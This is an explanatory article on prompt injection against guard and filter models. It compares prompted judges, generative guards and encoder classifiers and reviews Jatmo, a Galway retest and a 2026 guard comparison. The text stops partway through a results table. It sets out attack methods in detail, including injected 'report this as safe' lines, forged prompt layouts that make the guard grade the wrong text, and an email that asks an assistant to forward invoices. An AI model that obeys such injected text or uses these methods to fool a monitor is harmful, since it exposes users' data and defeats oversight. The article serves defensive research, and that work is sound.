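# Can a filter model be subverted by prompt injection, and is a narrow classifier easier to control than a general assistant?

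## Filter models and the three ways they can fail

A guard, or filter, is a model that judges whether a text is malicious or breaks a policy before an application acts on it. Developers place guards in front of large language models (LLMs) that read email, summarise web pages or operate other software, because much of the text those models receive comes from strangers. The protected model is the one that receives the text the guard lets through. Vendors also use "guardrail", "detector" and "safety classifier" to mean much the same thing as "guard".

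A filter model has to read suspect text to judge it, and many filter models are language models, so text written to misdirect the protected model can also include text meant to mislead the filter. Engineers have argued since at least September 2022 about how much this matters and whether a filter that can only classify avoids the problem.

### Prompt injection and an early objection to filters

Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied as data contains instructions, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. Simon Willison (2022) described a harmless example by Riley Goodside in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Goodside told GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a text from English into French. The text included an instruction to ignore that direction and give a joke phrase as the translation, and GPT-3 printed "Haha pwned!!" instead of a French translation.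 The model had received the developer's instruction and the supplied text as one string, and nothing in the string marked which words it should obey.

Here the trick came from the person typing the prompt. Indirect prompt injection is more troublesome for applications. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as third-party data containing instructions that the model executes as if the user had given them. The data can be a web page, a calendar invitation or an email.

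Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, argued that using another model to check text for prompt injection first was fundamentally flawed. His favourite counterexample, by Marco Bueno, was a short text with one sentence addressed to the protected model and a second asking the injection detector to report that no injection had taken place. He also expected filters to block innocent text. Early web forums stripped out anything resembling an HTML tag to stop malicious scripts, which left their users unable to discuss HTML. A translation service with an injection filter would likewise refuse to translate an article about prompt injection.

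Willison's most widely applicable argument in the post is that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good in security, because an adversary will look for the remaining 1% and find it. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and with 300 attempts about 95%. Assuming independence probably makes the defence look stronger than it is, since attackers keep whatever came closest and change it, and they can send a text that works once to a thousand other inboxes. An application can recover some protection by cutting off a sender after a few flagged messages. Willison contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which user input smuggles commands into a database query, because programmers have a known fix for it but not for a model that misses an attack. They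 prevent SQL injection by escaping the input or passing it to the database as a separate parameter, and if an attack still gets through, someone has made a mistake that they can locate and correct.

The first claim is that a guard built from a language model inherits that model's weakness. This depends on how the developer builds the guard, and experiments can test it. The second is that security requires a guarantee, which no statistical model provides. No experiment can rebut that, because a guard that withstands every attack in a test set may still fail against a new one. Anyone who requires a guarantee can therefore rule out such guards and look for designs that separate instructions from data. Willison did not require one for every application. He allowed that 95% might be enough for some and that others could have a person approve dangerous actions, and he said he hoped he was wrong.

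### Three designs

Suppose a company's assistant reads staff email and can send messages. One email looks like a supplier's delivery notice, but halfway down it asks the assistant to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. A guard that checks incoming email before the assistant reads it should flag this one. Developers build such guards in roughly three ways.

A prompted judge is a general instruction-following model that a developer prompts to act as a guard. The developer describes the task, a program pastes in the email, the model writes an answer, and the program searches the answer for a verdict. *PromptShield* (2025) includes a prompt of this type, with an explanation of prompt injection and an instruction to answer 1 or 0. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe AlignmentCheck, a more elaborate judge from Meta for agents (models that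 act through software tools). It reads the user's goal and the agent's earlier steps and latest action, then returns a structured record with an observation, reasoning and a true-or-false conclusion.

With this design the score is whatever the program extracts from free text, which can be a number. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five commercial and open models write a probability into their answers, because the service they used did not pass on the models' internal probabilities. They consider a stated probability weaker evidence of a model's confidence than an internal one. A specially trained guard can also answer this way, and *FlexGuard* (2026) presents one that writes out a numeric risk score. The extraction rule, which usually gets too little thought, has to cover answers that contain no verdict or several. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging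 the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned more than one verdict for a single input. Kanwat counted the input as flagged if any verdict was a violation; a program that read only the last verdict would have let through far more attacks of certain kinds.

A generative guard is a language model fine-tuned to classify. It reads a task description together with the content and answers with a label token (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit of text that a language model processes). The standard example is Meta's Llama Guard, built from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). Its input has four parts: a numbered list of forbidden categories, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation itself between plain-text markers, and the required output format. Its answer begins with "safe" or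 "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a line of category numbers. Training used examples from a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. In some examples, the researchers deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the guard would learn to apply only the categories listed in its input. Given the same sort of prompt, Llama 2 without the extra training produced only malformed answers. Fine-tuning narrowed what the model writes and also taught it to depend on the task description in its input.

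An application need not wait for the guard to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program can read those for the two labels and compute

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where "yes" means that the content breaks the policy. Google's guard uses a slightly more general version. In *ShieldGemma* (2024) the score is (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α), where LL is the logarithm of a token's probability, T stretches or compresses the differences, and a positive α pulls the score towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, the settings in its evaluation, it reduces to the simple ratio. *Granite Guardian* (2024) first adds up the variants of each label, such as different capitalisations, among the most probable tokens.

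Dividing P(yes) by the sum of P(yes) and P(no) hides how likely the model was to give a verdict at all. If P(yes) is 0.60 and P(no) is 0.20, the score is 0.75. If they are 0.003 and 0.001, the score is still 0.75, although the model had a 99.6% chance of writing something other than a verdict. In *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023), the two probabilities summed to almost 1, so P(yes) could serve as the score without any division. A developer can easily check that sum, and a sharp drop on some input suggests that the guard has stopped classifying.

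An encoder classifier is a small model that reads only the content and outputs class probabilities; it cannot write text. The encoder turns the email into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final layer computes a weighted sum z from them. With one output, the score is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any z to a value between 0 and 1. With several classes, each has its own z, and the softmax divides e^z for one class by the sum of e^z over all classes. Meta's first Prompt Guard was an encoder classifier with 86 million parameters, fine-tuned from the encoder mDeBERTa. Its successor, PromptGuard 2, keeps that size and adds a 22-million-parameter version.

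For two labels, the ratio of a generative guard is also a sigmoid of the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The two designs therefore share the last step of the arithmetic, but a generative guard's task is specified in the same input as the email, while an encoder's task is fixed in its weights.

The drawback is that nobody can tell an encoder at run time what the application is for. According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, the first Prompt Guard tried to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it didn't know the user's intent. They therefore restricted PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, meaning recognisable attempts to override a model's instructions. Our delivery notice politely asks for some invoices and may not use any of these techniques, so PromptGuard 2 may miss it.

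Some products don't fit any of the three descriptions exactly. TypeSafe AI's Jev, the main subject of the study by Li and colleagues, returns probabilities instead of text, as an encoder does, but the developer supplies its questions at run time.

Any guard that outputs a score clears content when the score falls below a threshold, often 0.5, and flags it otherwise. A guard that returns only a label clears whatever it labels safe, and its developer has no threshold to adjust.

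### One email, three failures

If the attacker knows there is a guard, they will try to get a "safe" verdict on an email that still contains the request for the invoices.

In hijacking, the guard follows an instruction in the content it was meant to judge. The attacker adds a sentence to the delivery notice telling any checking model to report the message as safe, and the guard does so without assessing the message. This is Bueno's trick from 2022. *LlamaFirewall* lists it among the limitations of AlignmentCheck under the name guardrail injection, and the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats instructions inside the judged content as a main class of attack. Prompted judges are the most obvious candidates because they depend on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to carry out requests found in its input. A generative guard could in principle be hijacked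 too. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks" and that it will still complete arbitrary text when prompted as a chat model. An encoder classifier cannot carry out a request, so it classifies an injected instruction like any other text. The instruction may still lower the score or, if it resembles attacks from the training data, raise it.

In target substitution, the content leads the guard to grade a different text from the one the application will use, without giving the guard any instruction. Suppose the attacker leaves the delivery notice unchanged and adds lines below it that imitate the layout of the guard's own prompt, ending in a second message about a team lunch. The guard grades the lunch message instead and correctly classifies it as harmless. The application then passes the entire email to the assistant, including the part about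 invoices. Kanwat calls this target rebinding and points out that telling a guard to ignore instructions inside the content does not help here, because the guard has not followed one.

Prompted judges and generative guards are both vulnerable to this form of attack, since each reads the task and the content in one stream. An encoder has no task description for the attacker to copy, but it can still grade the wrong text in a simpler way, by reading only part of a long input. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) discusses this problem for a guard trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Scoring only the beginning of a text misses whatever comes after a long stretch of filler, and scoring only the end misses the beginning. The paper's solution is to score both, which covers about twice the training length.

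The third failure is evasion, in which the guard performs its own task on the right text but gets the answer wrong because the attacker chose the input to mislead it. In this example, the attacker rewrites the request for the invoices until it sounds like routine bookkeeping, and the guard processes the whole email but scores it 0.3. All three designs are vulnerable, as is any classifier that makes mistakes, because an attacker can search for the inputs it gets wrong.

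These failures all produce a "safe" verdict on a malicious email, so telling them apart takes an experiment. Kanwat varied the second message at the end, which is normally harmless. If a guard is obeying a command to say "safe", it should not matter whether that message is about a lunch or a bomb. If it is grading the second message, it should flag the one about a bomb. If the forged layout works equally well with either message, as it did with ShieldGemma, the explanation is closer to ordinary evasion. The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different repair. Training a guard to disregard commands does not protect it against forged layouts, and fixing both problems would not help with a well-disguised request.

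Even if the filter wrongly clears an email, the company loses its invoices only if the assistant reads the email, follows the request in it, and has permission to send the files. Many injections fail at that stage. Chennabasappa and colleagues replayed runs of ten models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents meet malicious instructions during office-type tasks, and 17.6% of the attacks succeeded with no guard present. Those models date from about 2024 and faced one style of attack, so the figure will not carry over to other systems, but it does show that a wrong verdict does not always lead to an executed command. Kanwat measures success only at the guard, and so treats the bypass figures as an upper bound on harm.

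The scoring rule also limits what a subverted guard can do by itself. If the application reads only two label probabilities, or the output of an encoder, the attacker can do no more than cause a wrong score between 0 and 1. A prompted judge that writes out its reasoning can also be made to write text the attacker chose, which is a further problem if a log-reading tool or another model takes that text as input.

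### Measuring a guard

Two rates describe a guard when nobody is attacking it. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of malicious items it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. Neither is enough to judge a guard on its own, since a guard that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates.

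Many papers summarize the trade-off with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Models with similar AUCs can still detect very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's internal English test, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the larger PromptGuard 2 model had 0.98. When Chennabasappa and colleagues set each model's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, the old model detected 21.2% of attacks and the new one detected 97.5%. Someone who filters ordinary mail needs this comparison at a fixed false-positive rate.

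The bypass rate is the share of items flagged without attack that the guard clears under attack. Kanwat counts this way, as do Li and colleagues, because an attack cannot make a guard miss what it was already missing. This isolates the effect of the attack but leaves out the malicious items the guard misses without one. A guard that flags 30 of 100 malicious emails, and still flags all 30 under attack, has a bypass rate of 0%, yet 70 malicious emails reach the assistant. If another guard flags 90 and clears 18 of those under attack, its bypass rate is 20%, but only 28 get through. If d is the detection rate without attack and b the bypass rate, the share that gets through under attack is (1 − d) + d × b, assuming the attack does not cause the guard to flag items it used to miss.

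Real guards differ this much. In Kanwat's benchmark, with no attack and a threshold of 0.5, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 72.0% of the harmful items and Alibaba's small Qwen3Guard missed 10.7%. ShieldGemma flagged 2.8% of the benign items and Qwen3Guard flagged 27.8%, on a set that deliberately included questions guards tend to flag by mistake. A bypass rate for ShieldGemma therefore covers only about 28% of the harmful items, presumably the more blatant ones, while one for Qwen3Guard covers about 89%.

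Most of these rates come from small samples, so careful papers include a 95% interval, a range computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Kanwat mostly uses the Wilson interval, which gives sensible ranges even for rates near 0% and 100%. When an attack clears none of n flagged items, the interval's upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), which is 1.3% for 300 items and 11% for 30. A result of no successful attacks in 30 trials is therefore still compatible with a true success rate of about 11%.

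Li and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap, which randomly resamples the observed results 10,000 times and measures the spread. If every observed attack failed, every resample contains only failures, and the reported interval runs from 0 to 0. For the 79 harmful requests that Jev flagged, the Wilson method would put the upper end near 5%, so those zeros are less certain than they appear. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence that two guards really differ, but overlapping intervals usually don't settle whether they do.

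Noise can come from the judge as well as from sampling, because a prompted judge can give different answers to the same text. Li and colleagues found that their five judges changed their decision on 4.0 to 8.6% of repeated inputs with no attack. A 5% bypass rate against such a judge may therefore not reflect any effect of the attack.

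## Choosing a model that was not trained to follow instructions

Willison's first claim in 2022 was that a guard built from a language model inherits that model's tendency to follow instructions in its input. One reply is to build the guard from a model without that tendency. If a model has only been trained to classify emails as harmless or malicious, a sentence in the delivery notice telling it to report the email as safe should not work as an instruction.

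That reply makes four claims: hijacking exploits instruction-following that a model learned in training; a model trained only to classify never learns it; the classifier's input contains only the email, so no part of it is treated as an instruction; and its output is only a label, so a successful attack can cause nothing worse than a wrong label. A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

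### Jatmo

The fullest early version of the argument is in *Jatmo* (2023), by Piet, Alrashed and colleagues, most of whom worked at UC Berkeley. The paper aims to protect applications in general, such as a tool that summarises product reviews, rather than to build guards. It attributes prompt injection to two causes. First, the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside data through the same channel, so it can confuse them. Second, instruction tuning has taught the model to follow instructions in its input, and it may do so even in the part meant as data.

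An application normally calls M(P + D), where M is a general instruction-tuned model, P is a prompt the developer wrote once, and D is data that can come from anyone. Jatmo replaces this call with F(D), where F is a separate model that does only the task described in P. For the company that received the delivery notice, M(P + D) would be a prompted judge that reads a description of malicious email followed by the email, and F(D) would be a model that reads only the email. Piet and colleagues took the idea from the parameterised queries that programmers use against SQL injection.

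To produce F, the developer first collects inputs for the task. A general model, called the teacher, answers each one with the prompt in place, so that Rᵢ = M(P + Dᵢ). The developer then fine-tunes a base model on these pairs until F(Dᵢ) gives Rᵢ. The teacher is vulnerable to injection, but this does no harm as long as it receives only benign inputs. Piet and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher and OpenAI's davinci-002 as the base model. With 400 real training examples, the fine-tuned models kept 98% of the teacher's quality. For developers with no data, GPT-4 can generate the inputs. With one real example and 800 generated ones, the models kept 96%.

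A guard has to learn from malicious emails as well as benign ones, but the teacher, a general model that labels the emails, may obey the injection in a malicious email and label it safe. The guard then learns to label such emails as safe too. Piet and colleagues allow developers to use known correct answers instead of the teacher's, which seems the better choice for a filter. People can label the attacks, or the developer can insert them into ordinary emails and so know which emails contain one.

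Developers of large guards use general models as labellers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of over 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people. The team labelled the rest by combining the answers of several general Qwen models in a vote. On human-labelled examples, the combined labels had an F1 score above 0.9, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Voting helps when an injection changes the answer of one model, but probably helps less when related models share a weakness.

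Piet and colleagues tested Jatmo on seven tasks. Four involved writing text: summaries of code, product reviews and news, and translation into French. The other three involved classifying or scoring the sentiment of film reviews, the toxicity of comments, and the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers tried 13 injections on each task, ten from a public prompt-hacking contest and three they wrote for that task. They placed each injection at the start, middle and end of the input, and reported the most successful one for each position.

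The best injections succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-3.5-Turbo, but less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. The Jatmo success rate for each task and position was zero, except for 2% on review summaries and 1% on news summaries. The paper also reports a total of two successes in 23,400 attacked inputs. That denominator matches six tasks with 100 test inputs and 39 variants each, so it seems to leave out the seventh task. The two successes also seem to leave out the news case, though the rate is tiny with or without it.

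These attacks were not optimised. The researchers chose the ten contest injections for their success against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and found the other three by trying several by hand. The paper describes no automated search against the Jatmo models and no attack that adjusted to their responses. Piet and colleagues say that more sophisticated attacks might exist, and that they did not design Jatmo to stop evasion by adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a model do its own task badly.

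The two models also differed in several ways. GPT-3.5-Turbo had instruction tuning and a prompt in its input, while the Jatmo model had neither but had extra training on the task. The Jatmo model's resistance to injection could come from any of these differences. Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model would not prevent injection, because the model would already be able to interpret many tasks, but they did not test this.

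### The Galway retest

Suri and McCrae of the University of Galway did test it in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (December 2025). They fine-tuned three base models by the Jatmo method and gave the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo the same training data. The task was to summarise beauty-product reviews in groups of three. GPT-3.5 wrote the 1,500 summaries used as training answers.

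They generated the attacks with an adapted version of HouYi, a framework that recombines and mutates injections and keeps those that work. They rewrote its scoring and replaced its automatic mutations with rephrasings from ChatGPT, which they combined systematically. The resulting attacks are more varied than Jatmo's 13, though it is hard to tell how closely the attacks were adapted to each model. Each model was tested on 72 prompts telling it to append a marker word to its summary and 72 telling it to reveal the current date.

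| Fine-tuned model | Overlap with reference summaries | Marker word appended | Date revealed | Average success | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.29 | 13.80% | 5.55% | 9.68% | 6–16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.33 | 16.66% | 5.55% | 11.11% | 7–17% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.43 | 26.38% | 23.61% | 25.00% | 19–33% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.88 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 97–100% |

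The paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals in the last column use the Wilson method with 144 prompts per model, and they are probably too narrow because many of the prompts are variations on one another.

Every attack on the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo worked, as Piet and colleagues would have predicted. Narrow training on top of instruction tuning did not protect it. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that hijacking depends heavily on what a model learned before its narrow training. GPT-3.5-Turbo also differs from the other models in that it comes from another company, is presumably much larger, and was fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, whereas Suri and McCrae trained the others with a lighter method that leaves the original weights frozen. A cleaner experiment would take the base and chat versions of one model, such as Llama 2 7B, train both on the same reviews,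 and attack both.

Attacks on the base models succeeded far more often here than in the original study, where the success rate was close to zero. The attacks may have been better, but the injected instructions and the criteria for success also differed. Piet and colleagues told the model to abandon its task and counted an attack as successful only if the output contained the marker word and nothing else. Suri and McCrae counted a summary with the word added at the end as a success, although this departs less from the model's training. Their check for a revealed date accepted any text in the output that looked like a date, even if the model had copied it from a review. A model can also repeat a marker word from its input without following the injected instruction. Some of the recorded successes may therefore not be hijacking in the strict sense.

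Suri and McCrae also conclude that quality and vulnerability rise together, because the models that wrote better summaries were easier to hijack. Three narrow models are too few to establish this, since even if quality and vulnerability were unrelated, the two rankings would match one time in six. The two lowest success rates, 9.68% and 11.11%, differ by two successful prompts out of 144, so the pattern depends on one model, Qwen1.5-4B, being more vulnerable than the other two. Its pretraining data or chance variation in fine-tuning could explain that.

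GPT-3.5-Turbo is the only one of the four models with instruction tuning, which by itself could explain its 100%, even though it appears to fit the same line as the other three. Its quality score is also hard to compare with theirs because ROUGE-L rewards sharing a sequence of words with the reference summaries, which GPT-3.5 wrote. The Jatmo models don't fit a simple trade-off either, as they nearly matched their teacher and still resisted almost every attack. Testing the claim would require training one base model to several levels of quality, repeating each training run a few times, and attacking all the resulting models with the same prompts.

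### What pretraining leaves behind

Piet and colleagues reasoned that a base model cannot understand instructions, so a version of it fine-tuned on one task will not understand them either. But a base model is trained on a lot of text in which requests are followed by responses, such as forums, tutorials and exam papers. Suri and McCrae attribute the fact that their models still followed some imperatives to such text. They also found that mixed-language injections sometimes succeeded, and that programming vocabulary could switch a model from summarising reviews to writing code. They based these explanations on reading the outputs and did not test them.

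In a better test, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024), Hewitt, Liu and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned base models on a single kind of task and then gave them general requests, such as a question about how US states got their names. The five training datasets contained short Python programs, school mathematics problems, poems, recipes and chess games. Another language model compared each answer with one from an instruction-tuned version of the same base model, correcting for length, so a score of 50% would mean equal quality.

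Without further training, Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of these comparisons. Training it on a single kind of task raised this to 23.7% for mathematics problems, 22.9% for poems, 16.9% for Python and 14.6% for recipes. A second base model, OLMo 7B, showed the same pattern. A model trained only to write poems usually answered factual questions in ordinary prose.

Further experiments suggest that models have this ability before instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 1,030 good answers with the requests removed, and it then won 43.3% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version. When given a request, the base model gave the matching answer a higher probability than an answer to a different request in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The researchers also achieved a 24.4% win rate without any training by adding three handwritten rules that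 made the model end its answers sooner, repeat itself less, and use 15 particular tokens more or less often. On this evidence, instruction tuning mostly brings out a connection between requests and answers formed in pretraining, and other kinds of training can bring it out by accident.

So a language model can learn to follow instructions even when its training is narrow. It is less clear how much this matters for guards, because Hewitt and colleagues gave the model each request on its own, not hidden inside a review or an email. A model that answers a question given on its own may still ignore a command in the middle of its usual kind of input.

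The model trained on mathematics answered in the style of its training data when a request resembled a mathematics problem, and answered most other requests normally, with only small traces of that style. This may help explain why Jatmo was nearly immune to prompt injection, since most of its attacked inputs were still largely reviews, articles or code. The injection that succeeded on review summaries was considerably longer than the rest of the input, so the whole no longer looked much like a set of reviews. Two successes are too few to confirm the explanation, but they suggest that some tests of a narrow guard should use inputs that consist mostly of the attack.

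Chess was the exception among the five datasets. Models trained on chess games kept producing chess games whatever the request, and their win rates stayed close to those of the original models. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nearly all games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the output very predictable. A guard's output is even more predictable because it begins with one of two or three labels, so training on labels may suppress free-form answers better than training on poems does. But the guard still has to choose a label, and an instruction in the content might influence that choice.

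The term "base model" has also become less clear. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and they used OLMo because its developers had not intentionally done so. A newer model sold as a base model may have been trained on many examples of instructions being followed. Hewitt and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a model adapted to one task to give it the same safety tests as a general chatbot.

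### From written text to labels

The Galway attacks all targeted a summariser, and most of Jatmo's tasks involved writing. Jatmo's three classification and scoring tasks seem closer to a guard's work, and no injection succeeded on any of them. But Piet and colleagues counted an injection as successful only if the model printed the marker word, and a model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a comment is toxic is unlikely to print anything else. An attacker who wants a toxic comment to pass needs the model to answer "No". That wrong answer would not have counted as a success, so the 0% for toxicity detection does not rule out that an attacker could have changed the verdict.

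The same test would be meaningless for an encoder classifier, which cannot print a marker word. These studies are still relevant to guards because they provide evidence that a model's earlier training affects how readily it obeys text in its input. Their success rates do not apply, because someone attacking a guard has a different goal.

A request can also change the guard's verdict without being obeyed. Suppose the delivery notice contains a request to mark it as safe, and the guard's score falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The guard may have carried out the request, or the added words may have made the email look more like the harmless mail in its training data. The email gets through either way, but a developer can get some idea of which happened by adding a request for each verdict in turn. If the guard obeys, a request for "safe" should lower the score and a request for "malicious" should raise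 it. If it has learned to treat any such request as a sign of attack, both should raise the score. Even if the scores move in opposite directions, that would not prove obedience, since the words "safe" and "malicious" may themselves affect the score.

The comparison with SQL parameters also fails here. A database stores or compares a parameter without executing it, so the value cannot change what the query does. A classifier's verdict, however, has to depend on the content. Taking the task description out of the input stops an attacker from rewriting the task in words, but the model still uses every word of the email to calculate the score. An attacker can therefore have plenty of influence over the verdict even when a narrow guard has no slot for instructions.

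Because an F(D) model lacks this slot, a company that uses one as its guard also has to retrain it whenever the rules change. Inan and colleagues measured what Llama Guard gained from having its policy in the input, using an OpenAI moderation dataset whose categories differed from those in Llama Guard's training. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories. Without retraining, it scored 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt and 0.872 with fuller descriptions and a few examples, ahead of OpenAI's own moderation tool at 0.856. Having the policy in the input also gives an attacker a task layout to imitate, which makes target substitution possible.

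Limiting a model's output to a label protects many applications. A model that can only answer "positive" or "negative" about a film review cannot leak a password or send an email. But when the model is a guard for another model that can send emails, a wrong label is usually all the attacker wants. That label can lead to harm elsewhere, such as to the company's invoices, even though the guard itself can do nothing worse than mislabel a text.

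Encoders can output only labels or scores, but a generative guard can usually still write text, and testers have caught some guards answering a request instead of classifying it. *ShieldGemma* includes a training prompt that tells the model to start with "Yes" or "No" and then explain its reasoning. Inan and colleagues hired outside testers to attack Llama Guard and reported that it posed no risks beyond those of the pretrained Llama 2. They added that it had no safety training for use as a chat model. Reading only its label probabilities doesn't remove its ability to write text.

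### What the main guards start from

Someone choosing a guard can check its documentation to see which model it was built from. Five widely used guards are all called "classifiers", but the models they were built from differ more than that name suggests.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says that its guard was built from gpt-oss, a pair of open general-purpose reasoning models. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, hipocap's copy of Meta's card, says that Prompt Guard 2 was built from two small Microsoft encoders.

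| Guard | Starting model | Task description in the input | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, first version | Llama 2 7B, a base model | Yes | Label and category numbers | Inan and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2, instruction-tuned | Yes | "Yes" or "No" | *ShieldGemma* |
| Qwen3Guard, generative version | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | Yes | Severity label and category | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
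| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss, general reasoning models | Yes | Reasoning and label | OpenAI |
| Prompt Guard 2 | mDeBERTa-base or DeBERTa-xsmall, encoders | No | Benign or malicious | hipocap |

Three of the five started as models that already followed general instructions. Llama Guard did not, but Inan and colleagues describe its training as instruction tuning. They trained it to apply only the categories in its prompt, which taught it to follow instructions in the prompt, though a much smaller range of them than a general assistant follows. A buyer who knew only that it came from a base model would probably assume, wrongly, that it follows no instructions.

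Enough training on labels might remove an instruction-tuned model's tendency to follow instructions. ShieldGemma's developers used 10,500 training examples, about as many as Llama Guard had, and the Qwen Team used more than a hundred times that number. Neither figure shows how much general instruction-following remained. The Qwen Team also explicitly set up classification as an instruction-following task, in which its guard reads definitions of the task, the policy and the categories before the conversation.

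OpenAI went furthest in this direction. Its guard reasons about whatever policy the developer supplies at run time, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents this as the main feature. The reason to use it is that it follows written instructions well. The developer wants it to follow the policy completely while ignoring any instructions in the content it classifies, although both arrive as text.

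Prompt Guard 2 comes closest to the model in the original argument. It is built on encoders that learned language by spotting which words in a text had been replaced, and they were not trained to respond to requests. Prompt Guard 2's own training data does contain many instructions, both ordinary requests to language models and injections, but the model learns to recognise attempts to override instructions rather than to carry them out. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so an application has to split a long email into pieces and check each one. Its model card still lists adaptive attacks as a limitation, but because the model doesn't follow instructions, those attacks have to work by evading detection.

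Besides its generative version, Qwen3Guard has a streaming version with an added component that classifies each token as a protected model produces it. Like an encoder's final layer, this component returns a class instead of writing an answer, but the underlying model is still a large language model. Limiting the output does not determine what the rest of the network learned in pretraining.

Narrowness is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer has to consider the starting model, the input and the output separately. If the company's rules on email rarely change and it mainly fears recognisable attempts to override instructions, an encoder is narrow in all three ways and has a low running cost. If the company needs to tell the filter that requests for invoices from unknown suppliers are suspicious, it will probably want a guard model that takes a written policy as input, and it should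 assume that this model will follow other instructions to some degree.

An intermediate option, which none of the five guards uses, is to fine-tune a base language model on the company's own labelled email, with no task description in the input, much as Jatmo would. Such a guard could learn what the company considers a suspicious request, and its input would contain no task layout for an attacker to copy. It would still need retraining whenever the policy changed. It would also depend on base models remaining available, which already worried Piet and colleagues in 2023, when they saw providers moving towards offering only instruction-tuned models.

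## Comparing a general model with a trained classifier

The tests of Jatmo compared narrow models with general ones, but they looked for words in the output, which reveals little about a guard's verdicts. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared guards. They gave general models and trained classifiers the same malicious texts, then added the same attacks and counted how many verdicts changed.

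They tested eight systems. Five were prompted judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three open-weight models from the GLM family. Two were trained guards: Llama Guard 3 (an 8-billion-parameter successor to the first Llama Guard) and Prompt Guard 2 (in both its sizes). The eighth, Jev, belongs to neither group.

The comparison used four tasks, with 100 cases per condition. The moderation task required the systems to catch harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and pass benign requests that resemble them. For injection detection, they had to say whether a tool's output contained an instruction aimed at the assistant. These cases came from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and each was paired with a copy that had harmless filler in place of the instruction. For routing, they had to decide whether the assistant should finish the user's job or take the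 action the attacker wanted. The fourth task was to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones.

For each case, a program produced one attacked text and sent it to every system in the format that system expects. The same policy then turned each system's probabilities into actions. In moderation, the policy blocked a request when the probability of a serious hazard reached 0.70 and sent it to a human reviewer at 0.35. A severity score of 2 or more changed a review to a block. Anything other than a pass counted as flagged. In injection and phishing detection, a text was flagged when the system's probability reached 0.5.

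### A judge that returns only probabilities

TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. A developer sends Jev a text and questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and it returns a probability for each answer. The answers can be yes or no, a list of up to 255 options, or a scale of 2 to 10 steps. For the delivery notice, the developer might ask whether the email contains an instruction meant to change the assistant's behaviour, and Jev might return 0.91 for yes. Because Jev writes no text, the developer's program doesn't have to extract a verdict from a written reply.

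When a question offers a choice, Jev also returns a confidence of (n × p − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and p is the highest probability among them. With two options, the confidence is 0.8 if the top probability is 0.9, and 0 if both probabilities are 0.5.

*DecisionRobust* (2026) contrasts Jev, which takes its questions at run time, with classifiers built on BERT, an early encoder, whose labels are fixed in training. Jev's output is as narrow as an encoder's, but its input resembles that of a generative guard. The model Jev was trained from is unknown. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the first studies of Jev, reports that TypeSafe calls it "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture, its training data or the reward used to train it. If Jev turns out to be hard to hijack, nobody outside TypeSafe can say whether that is because it had no instruction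 tuning.

### Detection without an attack

The table gives detection rates on unattacked inputs, with false positive rates in brackets. The paper gives no false positive rate for Prompt Guard 2 in moderation. The time is the median for one decision.

| System | Moderation | Injected tool results | Phishing | Time |
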